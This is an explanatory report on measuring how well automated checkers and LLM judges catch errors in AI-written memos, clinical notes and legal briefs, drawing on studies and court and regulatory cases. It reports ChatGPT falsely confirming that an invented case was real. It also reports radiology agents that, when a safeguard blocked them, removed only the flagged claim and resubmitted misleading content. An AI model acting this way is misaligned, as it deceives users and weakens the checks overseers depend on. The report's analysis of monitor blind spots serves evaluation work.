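Even a few hundred expert labels avoid these problems, because they measure the checker's errors directly. The simplest use is to correct the flag rate. Since some flags are false alarms and some faults go undetected, the share of memos that a checker flags isn't the share that are faulty. Rearranging the formula for P(X flags) gives

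true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / discrimination

If a checker flags 30% of memos, with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%, the true error rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 40%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for LLM judges.

Dividing by discrimination magnifies any error in the numerator. The best structural audit of the urology traces had a false-alarm rate of 47.5% and a discrimination of about 0.17. With those values, the formula would estimate a true error rate of 15% if the audit flagged 50% of a new batch, and 27% if it flagged 52%. That two-point difference in the flag rate could easily be due to chance, but it changes the estimate by 12 points.

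The false-alarm and detection rates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That example is unusually favourable because the judge marks 30% of answers correct, as it would if every answer were wrong. The estimated accuracy is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the judge marked 50% correct, the same 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

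The bank could also ignore the checker and report the share of the 200 memos that the experts found faulty, which is often the better choice. Lee and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for the correction to beat the experts' own count. For a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the condition implies that discrimination must exceed about 0.71, however many answers the judge grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another test, AlpacaEval.

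### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' labels and uses the checker only to make the estimate more precise. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small labelled sample with a model's predictions on a large unlabelled one. For the bank, the formula is

estimate = flag rate on all memos + (experts' error rate in the sample − flag rate in the sample)

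Suppose the checker flags 30% of all memos. In a random sample of 200, it flags 28% and the experts find faults in 40%. The checker's figure for the sample is 12 points too low, so the bank adds 12 points to the overall 30% and reports 42%. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the checker's flags less weight if they predict the experts' verdicts poorly.

The table compares these methods for a bank with 10,000 memos and expert labels for a random 200 of them, assuming that 40% of memos are faulty. The 95% margins are calculated from the standard variance formulas.

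| Method | Checker with discrimination 0.50 | Checker with discrimination 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' count alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±10.9 | ±41 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.4 | ±8.9 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ±5.8 | ±6.7 |

With the better checker, 200 expert labels are as useful as about 280 without it. With the weaker one, which has the error rates of the urology audit, they are as useful as about 205, so running it on 10,000 memos adds almost nothing to the experts' work.

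Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction still works if the share of faulty items has changed since the experts labelled their sample, as long as the checker's detection and false-alarm rates have not. A bank could therefore reuse last year's labels. Prediction-powered inference would generally give a biased answer with those labels, so it needs experts to label a sample of current memos.

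But a checker's error rates can change when a different model writes the memos. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges grade answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with a shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points. The judge's discrimination was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when discrimination is low.

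### Choosing which items the experts label

All these calculations assume that the labelled items resemble the rest. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows how much the choice of sample can matter. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Crayton checked the scorer on two samples, one that deliberately included many difficult responses and one with equal numbers from each model and prompt.

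| | Difficult sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 550 | 288 |
| Detection rate | 66% | 97% |
| False-alarm rate | 14% | 11% |
| Discrimination | 52 points | 86 points |
| Share of flags that were right (precision) | 68% | 87% |

For prompts that appealed to an authority, precision rose from 63% to 97%. The scorer was the same in both samples. A difficult sample is useful for finding out how a checker fails, but a bank that used it to estimate the checker's everyday performance would be far too pessimistic. (The reference labels came from another language model, not from people, so errors common to the two models wouldn't show up in either column.)

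High overall accuracy didn't guarantee accurate comparisons between prompts either. In the balanced sample, the scorer's false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% across prompts, although that spread could be chance because there were so few responses per prompt. Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched cases. Expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points when measured by the scorer, but by 2.3 points when measured by the reference labels, and that smaller increase could have been zero. For another pair of prompts, correcting for the scorer's error rates gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The interval was this wide because only 48 labelled responses per prompt were available to estimate those error rates.

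Experts rarely review a random sample of outputs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that reviewers tend to concentrate on fluent or high-impact outputs and leave weaker ones unlabelled. Their proposed method uses only confirmed good judgements as labels and looks for unlabelled judgements that resemble them, but it assumes that good judgements cluster together in a model's internal representation.

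To estimate the checker's detection rate, a bank's experts need to review some of the memos it passed, because those contain every fault it missed. Reviewing only flagged memos would show just how many flags are right. A purely random sample would include passed memos but few faults when faults are rare. If 2% of memos are faulty, 200 random memos contain only about four faults. The bank can sample flagged memos more heavily, provided that it also samples unflagged ones, records each memo's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

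## Which combinations of checks catch the most errors?

Suppose the bank has two checks whose errors are independent. The first flags 70% of faulty memos and 10% of sound ones, and the second flags 60% of faulty memos and 15% of sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 memos are faulty. The bank can send a memo to a loan officer if either check flags it, or only if both do.

If one flag is enough, both checks miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of faults, and 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of sound memos pass without a flag. If the bank requires both flags, the checks catch 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of faults and wrongly flag 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5% of sound memos.

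| Rule | Faults caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Flags that are right | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 35 | 95 | 27% | 60 points |
| Second check alone | 30 | about 143 | 17% | 45 |
| Either check flags | 44 | about 223 | 16% | 64.5 |
| Both checks flag | 21 | about 14 | 60% | 40.5 |

If the bank adds the second check to the first and reviews every memo that either one flags, it finds nine more faults and gets 128 more false alarms. The bank should add the second check if missing a fault is worse than reviewing about 14 sound memos.

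A bank that requires both flags can save money by running the second check only on the 130 memos that the first one flagged. *MAM-AI* (2026) took this approach to evaluate a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A detector, Lynx, checked all 2,989 answers and flagged too many, with a precision of only 0.36 to 0.57. GPT-5 then rechecked each flagged answer and kept only the flags for contradictions and unsupported additions. This second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch faults that Lynx missed. *MAM-AI* argues that the audit shares no blind spot with the system because their models come from different families. That is optimistic, given how strongly the errors of nine judges from seven developers overlapped in Kohli's study.

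Overlap also matters greatly in the bank's case. If the second check catches only faults that the first also catches, the two together find 35, the same as the first alone. If they never miss the same fault, they find all 50. A check's own detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how many more faults it will catch when added to another check.

False alarms also increase with the number of checks. Ten independent checks with a 10% false-alarm rate each would together flag 65% of sound memos. In an extreme case, Panda's 30 accounting rules flagged every sound set of statements.

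### Planted faults in a simulated hospital

Ghafouri tested a combination of written rules and LLM judges on agents working in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system. The agents look up laboratory results, record vital signs and order drugs, tests or referrals. Two open-weight models attempted 315 tasks twice each. Ghafouri kept a run as sound only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. This left 137 agent runs. Ghafouri added 56 scripted runs, mostly where no suitable agent run existed, then made 416 copies of these 193 runs and put one fault in each copy.

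Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies separately, with four levels of evidence. The table shows the results from instructions to examine each step. The discrimination figures compare each faulty copy with its own original.

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, faults that leave the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, faults that change it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
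| Task and final answer | −1 point | 0 points | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

The zeros in the first row are unavoidable for faults that leave the answer unchanged, because the judge is given the same text in both versions. The judges still flagged more than half of the sound traces (56% when the instructions asked only for an overall verdict), so an evaluator who measured only the detection rate might have thought the judges were detecting these faults.

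After that, the record system's responses made the largest difference, raising overall discrimination by 39 points and cutting false alarms from 39% to 7%. Discrimination rose by 64 points for misreported values, such as a wrong potassium level, because a judge needs the true value for comparison.

Showing the agent's reasoning as well did not improve overall discrimination, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 18 points. Perhaps a wrong number looks more credible when the agent treats it as established in its reasoning. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed it. Clearer instructions about what counts as a fault might fix those cases.

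The next table gives detection rates by type of fault for the judges with all the evidence, and for the rule-based checker.

| Planted fault | Traces | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
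| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

Memo A resembles the skipped laboratory check, and memo B resembles the misreported value, which was the fault the judges found hardest to catch. Voting made that weakness worse, because when most judges tend to miss a fault, a majority vote misses it more often than a typical judge does.

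The checker and a majority of judges together caught 97% of the planted faults, counting a fault as caught if either flagged the trace. That is close to the roughly 96% expected if the two missed faults independently. For every fault type except misreported values, either the checker or the judge majority caught 100%, so the remaining misses, between 11 and 14 traces, must all be misreported values. They make up about a fifth of that type.

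Adding more judges helped much less. The best single judge had a discrimination of 81 points, and all six combined had only about 85 because their errors largely overlapped.

The benchmark's grader, which uses reference answers and rules about orders, caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 traces with a skipped laboratory check. The rule-based checker caught all 38. Together, the two would have caught every planted fault without an LLM judge, but a hospital has no reference answers for its real patients.

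### How far to trust the 97%

The checker could not raise false alarms in this experiment, because a trace had to pass it to count as sound, so any false alarms from the pair come from the judges. If the 85-point figure refers to the same majority vote that caught 87% of faults, the majority flagged about 2% of sound traces. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of traces were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest single judge's warnings would be right.

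The checker's rules also closely match the planted faults. They cover patient identity, laboratory checks before orders, dosing, reported values, and whether the agent submitted the orders it claimed. The checker caught every fault of five types but none of the wrong codes, for which Ghafouri describes no rule. Its 71% therefore mostly reflects how much the rules overlap with the planted faults.

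The share of faults caught by combining checks also depends on the mix of faults. If half of all faults were misreported values, the same pair of checks would catch about 90% of the total. Such a mix is plausible in finance, where wrong numbers made up most of the contradicted claims that Luo and colleagues found in investment memos.

Ghafouri also ran the checker on the agents' 1,260 unmodified runs. It flagged nine of the 587 runs that the grader accepted. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision, so these look like real procedural failures. Even if all nine flags were mistakes, they would be 1.5% of accepted runs, so the checker probably raises few false alarms on tasks like these.

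About 25% of all runs broke at least one rule, which works out to roughly 45% of the 673 runs that the grader rejected. If most of the rejected runs were really faulty, the checker catches a smaller share of agents' own errors than of planted ones. Some may have been rejected for reasons unrelated to clinical safety, so 45% isn't a proper detection rate. Ghafouri doesn't report the judges' verdicts on these runs, so the pair's performance on agents' own errors is unknown.

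### Layered checks on agents' own errors

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which six agents prepared documents such as summaries for cancer case meetings. The 48 invented cases came with a reference standard that neither the agents nor the safeguards had access to. In a second version of 43 cases, one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement.

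Each agent worked under three arrangements. The first had only basic system checks, such as whether the agent had permission to act. The second added 11 rules, such as requiring that a cited report exist and be current. The third also had an LLM checker, Gemma 4, review every entry before it reached the record. When an action was blocked, the agent was told why and could revise the action twice.

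| Safeguards | Attempts with a high-severity error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 19.4% | (no blocks) |
| Basic checks and rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| Basic checks, rules and LLM checker | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

Together, the rules and the LLM checker removed about a third of the high-severity errors. The reduction with the rules alone could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the blocked actions would have been fine, but the agents could revise them, so they completed about as many tasks correctly as before. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any claim about status that had no defined test.

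These figures measure errors left in the record, so they aren't directly comparable with Ghafouri's detection rates. A safeguard can detect an error that then goes uncorrected. A high-severity error remained in 24% of the attempts with at least one justified block. Sometimes the agent deleted only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

The misleading documents also exposed a weakness that the checks shared. In one case, a letter from another hospital put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The letter existed, belonged to the right patient and supported the false statement. Agents usually opened the altered document whether or not they then made an error, and 58% of the erroneous statements in these cases cited it, so the agents had apparently read the misleading information and believed it.

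The LLM checker could see every document the agent could, including any that contradicted the letter, but many errors still got through. Replacing Gemma 4 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents did not reduce errors further. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and having a person confirm that a task is complete, but neither proposal has been tested yet.

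### Two ways of looking for omissions

Fox and colleagues also compared their two fact-listing checks, one staged and one single-prompt, on the same 112 consultations, most of which supplied several faulty notes. The single-prompt check found a fault in 77 consultations, the staged check in 59, and at least one of the two in 84.

Independent checks with those rates would have caught about 95, so the two methods tend to miss the same consultations. Adding the staged method to the better one still caught seven more. Using both would raise few false alarms, at most ten among the 112 sound notes, since the methods separately flagged seven and three.

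Combining the single-prompt and staged methods hardly helps when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note, as the new loan payment probably would in memo A. The single-prompt method caught four of 57 such omissions, and the staged method caught none. A third check that lists facts the same way would probably have the same difficulty, which a rule requiring the calculation to include the new payment would avoid.

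### Finance: more checks or better evidence?

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines five groups of checks on financial answers: dates, sources, whether figures are comparable, arithmetic and the definitions of financial measures. A language model extracts the figures and their context, and fixed rules determine which checks apply. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes all of them. It rejects the answer if a check proves a violation, and abstains if the evidence is insufficient.

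The hardest test had 357 answers from financial agents, of which 190 were wrong. The table counts rejections and abstentions as flags, since a person would have to look at either.

| | LLM judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 70 of 190 (37%) | 169 of 190 (89%) |
| Right answers flagged | 12 of 167 (7%) | 98 of 167 (59%) |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points |

FinVerify missed 21 wrong answers and the judge missed 120, but FinVerify flagged eight times as many right answers. Both separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, but stricter flagging doesn't fully explain why FinVerify missed fewer errors. If random flags were added to the judge's until its false-alarm rate matched FinVerify's, the judge would catch 72% of the wrong answers, compared with FinVerify's 89%.

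FinVerify did far better than the judge on questions about subtotals in company filings. It rejected 94 of 96 wrong numerical answers and only 17 right ones, while the judge rejected 247 right ones. FinVerify could look up the filed figures and recalculate the subtotal, which in effect gave it a reference answer, whereas the judge had no access to the full filings.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge this difference in evidence. They also derived their five categories from the same 190 wrong answers they used in the test, and did not measure what each group of checks contributed. Their results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from combining checks and how much came from better evidence.

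A bank can also use agreement between two models to decide when to trust a check. *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) applies this idea to loan covenants, the financial conditions that a borrower must keep meeting. A small model translates a clause, such as one limiting debt to three times earnings, into a formula. A program called a solver then applies the formula to each quarter's figures and compares the result with another model's analysis.

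Formulas from one such model caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the errors in other models' analyses, with about 5% false alarms. Hall and Eiers then kept a formula only if a second, separately trained model had written one that the solver could prove equivalent. For the 92% of clauses that met this condition, false alarms fell to at most 0.8% and detection stayed between 94.4% and 99.7%. An analyst would handle the remaining clauses.

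Proving that two formulas are equivalent catches errors that comparing their answers on examples can miss. One in eight formulas that gave correct results on every test case was wrong for some other set of figures. But the test clauses were probably easier than average, because the researchers had kept only those that two other models interpreted identically. Ambiguous clauses in real agreements would create more work for the analyst. Two models could also misread a clause in the same way, and the solver would then prove their wrong formulas equivalent.

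### Law: names and relations

*HalluGraph* (Noël, Seidou and colleagues, 2025) combines a factual check with a more structural one. The first measures how many of the names, dates and provisions in a legal answer appear in the source or the question. The second measures how many of the stated relations between them also appear there. The combined score is a weighted average that gives the factual check about 70% of the weight.

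On 1,100 question-and-answer pairs about leases and court opinions, checking both names and relations gave an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Checking names alone gave 0.87, and checking relations alone gave 0.65. An entailment model scored 0.81.

The relation check added only two points, but it had little room to add more because many of the faults were substitutions that the name check is designed to catch, such as replacing the landlord's company with one the lease never mentions. The name check would pass an answer that made the landlord pay rent to the tenant, because it would contain only names from the lease. A test with many such reversals would better measure what the relation check contributes.

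### When an extra signal makes the result worse

Combining several LLM judges often brings little benefit. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), none of the three ensembles beat the best single model on any measure. Judges with different designs may make fewer of the same errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two such judges were both wrong on 4% to 13% of items, depending on the type of error. They shared the most errors on the hardest types.

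The method of combining the judges also matters. For answers from mental-health chatbots, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that a majority vote of three models scored 0.370, while a classifier trained to combine the models' outputs scored 0.729. Unlike the vote, the classifier required labelled examples.

*PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation with answer quality of 0.733 for "semantic quality" and 0.466 for "structural quality", figures taken from the same team's earlier paper, *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026). The term "structural quality" is misleading here because it covers length, format and repetition, not whether claims support one another. It is therefore closer to a fluency metric than to a structural audit.

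The semantic score has a different problem because it should correlate almost automatically with the researchers' measure of true quality. The score measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer, and the researchers measured quality by the answer's word overlap with a reference. The tasks were general question answering and news summaries, so the comparison provides no evidence on whether a structural audit would help a bank or a hospital.

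The earlier paper is more useful on combining signals. A weighted average of six signals correlated with quality at 0.513, well below the best single evaluator's 0.754. Two of the six, the answer's fit with the question and the agreement among evaluators, correlated negatively with quality. Dropping them raised the average's correlation to 0.760, barely better than the best evaluator alone. Both signals were harmful for question answering but slightly helpful for summaries, so a bank couldn't safely copy the weights from another task. It would need labelled examples of its own memos to learn which signals to drop.

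## Which checks would have caught the failures seen in courts, clinics and financial firms?

Most of the detection rates so far come from planted faults, invented cases or small samples. Courts, regulators and reporters have also described errors from ordinary work, often in enough detail to infer which check would have caught them. Nobody has run the checks on these documents, so the matches in this section are inferences. They also assume that each check works as intended, which is often optimistic.

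### Law: invented cases and misdescribed ones

A lawyer who files a brief in an American federal civil case certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that after reasonable inquiry they believe its legal arguments have a proper basis in law. Some courts have become more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to one state's rules under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A brief that cites only real authorities can therefore still fail this requirement if it cites them inaccurately.

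The best-known early failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, decided by a New York court in June 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, lists ten pieces of fabricated case law in it, all from ChatGPT. According to the judge's opinion, one of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. He was in effect using an LLM judge with no source document. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also written. A claim checker that accepted those copies as its source would have passed the brief, but searching for the case names in an independent legal database would have exposed the fabrication in minutes.

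Such cases have become common. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's count at about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year. By October 10, 2026, the database had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026). The count had roughly tripled in just over nine months, growing by about five cases a day. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) counts 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK.

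These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. They also include people who represented themselves, whom a Stanford CIS analysis of the American entries left out. They include only errors that somebody noticed. The database probably understates false accounts of real cases more than it understates invented cases, because the other side can easily notice that a case can't be found, but someone has to read the decision to discover a false account of it.

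Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist, although the cases were real. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

A lookup of case names would have passed both versions of that filing. A search of the decisions for each exact quotation would have flagged the original and passed the correction, which was just as misleading. Only a claim check against the text of the decisions could have caught both. This is harder than checking a figure in a loan file, because a decision can run to dozens of pages and the checker must find the right passage, then distinguish what the court decided from what it only discussed.

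Sometimes the misdescribed source is an exhibit or testimony rather than a case. Charlotin records fabricated and misrepresented material separately, and a Maryland entry from January 2026 lists one fabricated case, one fabricated exhibit or submission, and four misrepresented exhibits or submissions. Checking the case names would have caught one of those six problems. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, ChatGPT invented police testimony in that appeal. Every legal citation in such a brief could be correct, so a checker would need the trial transcript to find the invented testimony.

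The table matches four kinds of fault with three checks. The last row comes from a test of research tools discussed next.

| Fault in the brief | Lookup of case names | Claim check against the cited source | Support audit of the brief alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Catches it | Catches it, if a missing source counts as a failure | Misses it |
| The case is real but does not support the claim | Misses it | Should catch it | Misses it |
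| Invented testimony | Misses it | Catches it, given the trial transcript | Misses it |
| The case is real and supports the claim, but a later court overruled it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The support audit does badly at catching invented cases because the supposed holding is usually just what the argument needs. If the audit accepts the brief's description of the case as a premise, the conclusion follows. A fluency metric would do no better, because these passages read like ordinary legal prose.

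### What the tests of legal research tools measured

Some commercial legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of legal documents and give the results to a language model. This should reduce the number of invented cases, but the model may still describe real ones incorrectly. A Stanford-led study that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025 found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools, according to UNC Law Library.

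Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to three commercial tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The hallucination rate was roughly 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. These rates include more than invented cases, so a law firm that only looked up case names would miss many of the errors.

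One answer about abortion restrictions applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The case is real and contains that test, so the answer would pass a claim check against *Casey*. A required check of how later courts have treated each cited decision would catch the error. Lawyers already have databases for this, called citators, so a program could enforce the check without an LLM judge.

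Another question assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information. A support audit that treated the question as part of the trusted context could wrongly pass this answer, because it would count the false premise as support for the rest.

The questions date from 2024, and the products have changed since. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, published a newer comparison in October 2025. Three legal research products and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78% overall on American legal questions, and a group of lawyers scored 69%, which suggests that unaided lawyers are not an error-free standard. But the comparison included none of the three products in the Stanford-led test, and its scores combined several qualities, so it can't show how far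 hallucination rates have fallen.

A good check also has to run before the filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities. The judge did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. Looking up the case names takes seconds and would have fitted into the time available, but there might not have been time to read every cited decision.

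### Medicine: can the clinician check the recommendation?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device under American law. A 2016 statute exempts certain software that advises health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which products qualify. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not legally binding. It is dated January 29 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the January 29 text.

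Software must meet four conditions to be exempt:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision with recommendations instead of issuing a directive.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

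The fourth condition matters most here. According to the National Law Review, the agency considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it applies this condition. In one of the guidance's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can fall outside device rules, but software that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours can't.

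The condition concerns what the software is designed to let a clinician do, and does not require measuring how many errors clinicians then find. In the study of physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages, they caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. Even if a company displays a complete set of reasons and sources, most mistakes might still get through.

It also matters which basis the software displays. For a misread laboratory value, the clinician needs the original result next to the model's figure. For an omission, the clinician needs a list of relevant findings that the recommendation did not use, because a list of the sources the model used won't include the missing fact. The hint experiments showed that a model can give a medical argument for an answer it took from somewhere else. The clinician can check whether that argument is sound but not whether it produced the recommendation.

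### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Asgari and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for a company that sells such software, had clinicians compare GPT-4's drafts with the transcripts sentence by sentence. An error counted as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Statements without a basis in the transcript | Omissions |
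|---|---|---|
| How common | 1.47% of about 13,000 sentences in the notes | 3.45% of about 49,600 sentences in the transcripts |
| Share judged major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors | about 84 | about 286 |

An unsupported statement was more likely to be a major error than an omission was, but omissions were so much more common that they made up over three-quarters of the major errors. A perfect claim checker would have caught the 84 major unsupported statements, which were 23% of the major errors, and none of the 286 major omissions.

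Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one should find some of the remaining errors. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the best such method caught 37% of notes with an omission. If it caught the same share of the 286 omissions, it would find about 106 and bring the total to roughly half of the major errors. This estimate is rough because the 37% is a share of notes, not individual omissions, and the researchers had created the omissions themselves. GPT-4 is also an old model, so a hospital would need to count the errors in its own drafts.

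### The drug maker whose AI never mentioned a required step

The FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, in October 2025. The FDA's warning letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes a failure much like memo A. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records to comply with FDA rules. The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

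Before a company distributes a drug, it must validate its manufacturing process, which means collecting evidence that the process reliably produces what it should. Purolea had not done this. When inspectors pointed it out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. (This is the company's account. The letter contains no record of what anyone asked the agent.)

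The FDA letter does not identify a false statement in the AI-written documents. A claim check might have found nothing wrong, and a support audit might also have passed them because the procedures could all have been consistent with one another. An LLM judge with a good knowledge of drug manufacturing might have noticed the omission, but the results on omissions suggest that this check shouldn't be relied on. The dependable check is a list of required steps taken from the regulations. The documents would have immediately failed a query such as "the file contains a process validation report for each product".

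The agency told the company that its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent, and that its failure to check the documents had broken a federal rule. This makes clear who is responsible, but human review wouldn't necessarily have caught this omission, because the reviewer would have worked at a company that did not know about the requirement. The agency also advised hiring a qualified consultant if production resumed, which addresses the gap in knowledge more directly.

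No check on text could have caught the other violations in the letter. Inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. A model could write an excellent testing procedure, and a program could confirm that it included every step, even if nobody in the factory followed it. To detect that failure, a checker would also need the laboratory's results, much as the judges in the simulated hospital needed the record system's responses.

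### Banking: sound design and good outcomes

American bank regulators distinguish between conceptual soundness, which is whether a model's design makes sense, and outcomes analysis, which checks whether its results match what later happens. Both appear in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators on April 17, 2026.

A bank assesses conceptual soundness by examining the model's assumptions, choice of data, construction and testing. Where theory is hard to evaluate, the bank can use alternatives suggested in the guidance, such as comparing the model with others. For outcomes analysis, the bank compares outputs with real events, for example predicted defaults with actual ones. The third component is ongoing monitoring, in which the bank checks for changes in performance after the model enters use.

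Conceptual soundness corresponds only loosely to a structural audit, and outcomes analysis only loosely to a factual metric. A conceptual review examines the system that writes the memos, whereas a structural audit examines one memo at a time. If a model always left out the new loan, as in memo A, a good conceptual review should find the fault in its design. But if the model usually read incomes correctly and misread one, as in memo B, the review might find nothing wrong with the design.

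Outcomes analysis might detect both faults, because loans approved on bad calculations should default more often. But this could take years, and a higher default rate wouldn't show which step had gone wrong.

The April guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, calls these systems "novel and rapidly evolving" in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it covers neither a model that writes credit memos nor a small program that applies the 35% limit. It replaced guidance from 2011, is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and sets no enforceable standards. The regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices, and they expect banks to apply their ordinary risk controls to systems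 outside the guidance.

Part of the gap closed on November 4, when the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for bank examiners. The agency now uses "super intelligence", a term from a presidential order, for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC's framework document (2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that controls could increase with the harm a failure would cause, however technically sophisticated the system is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

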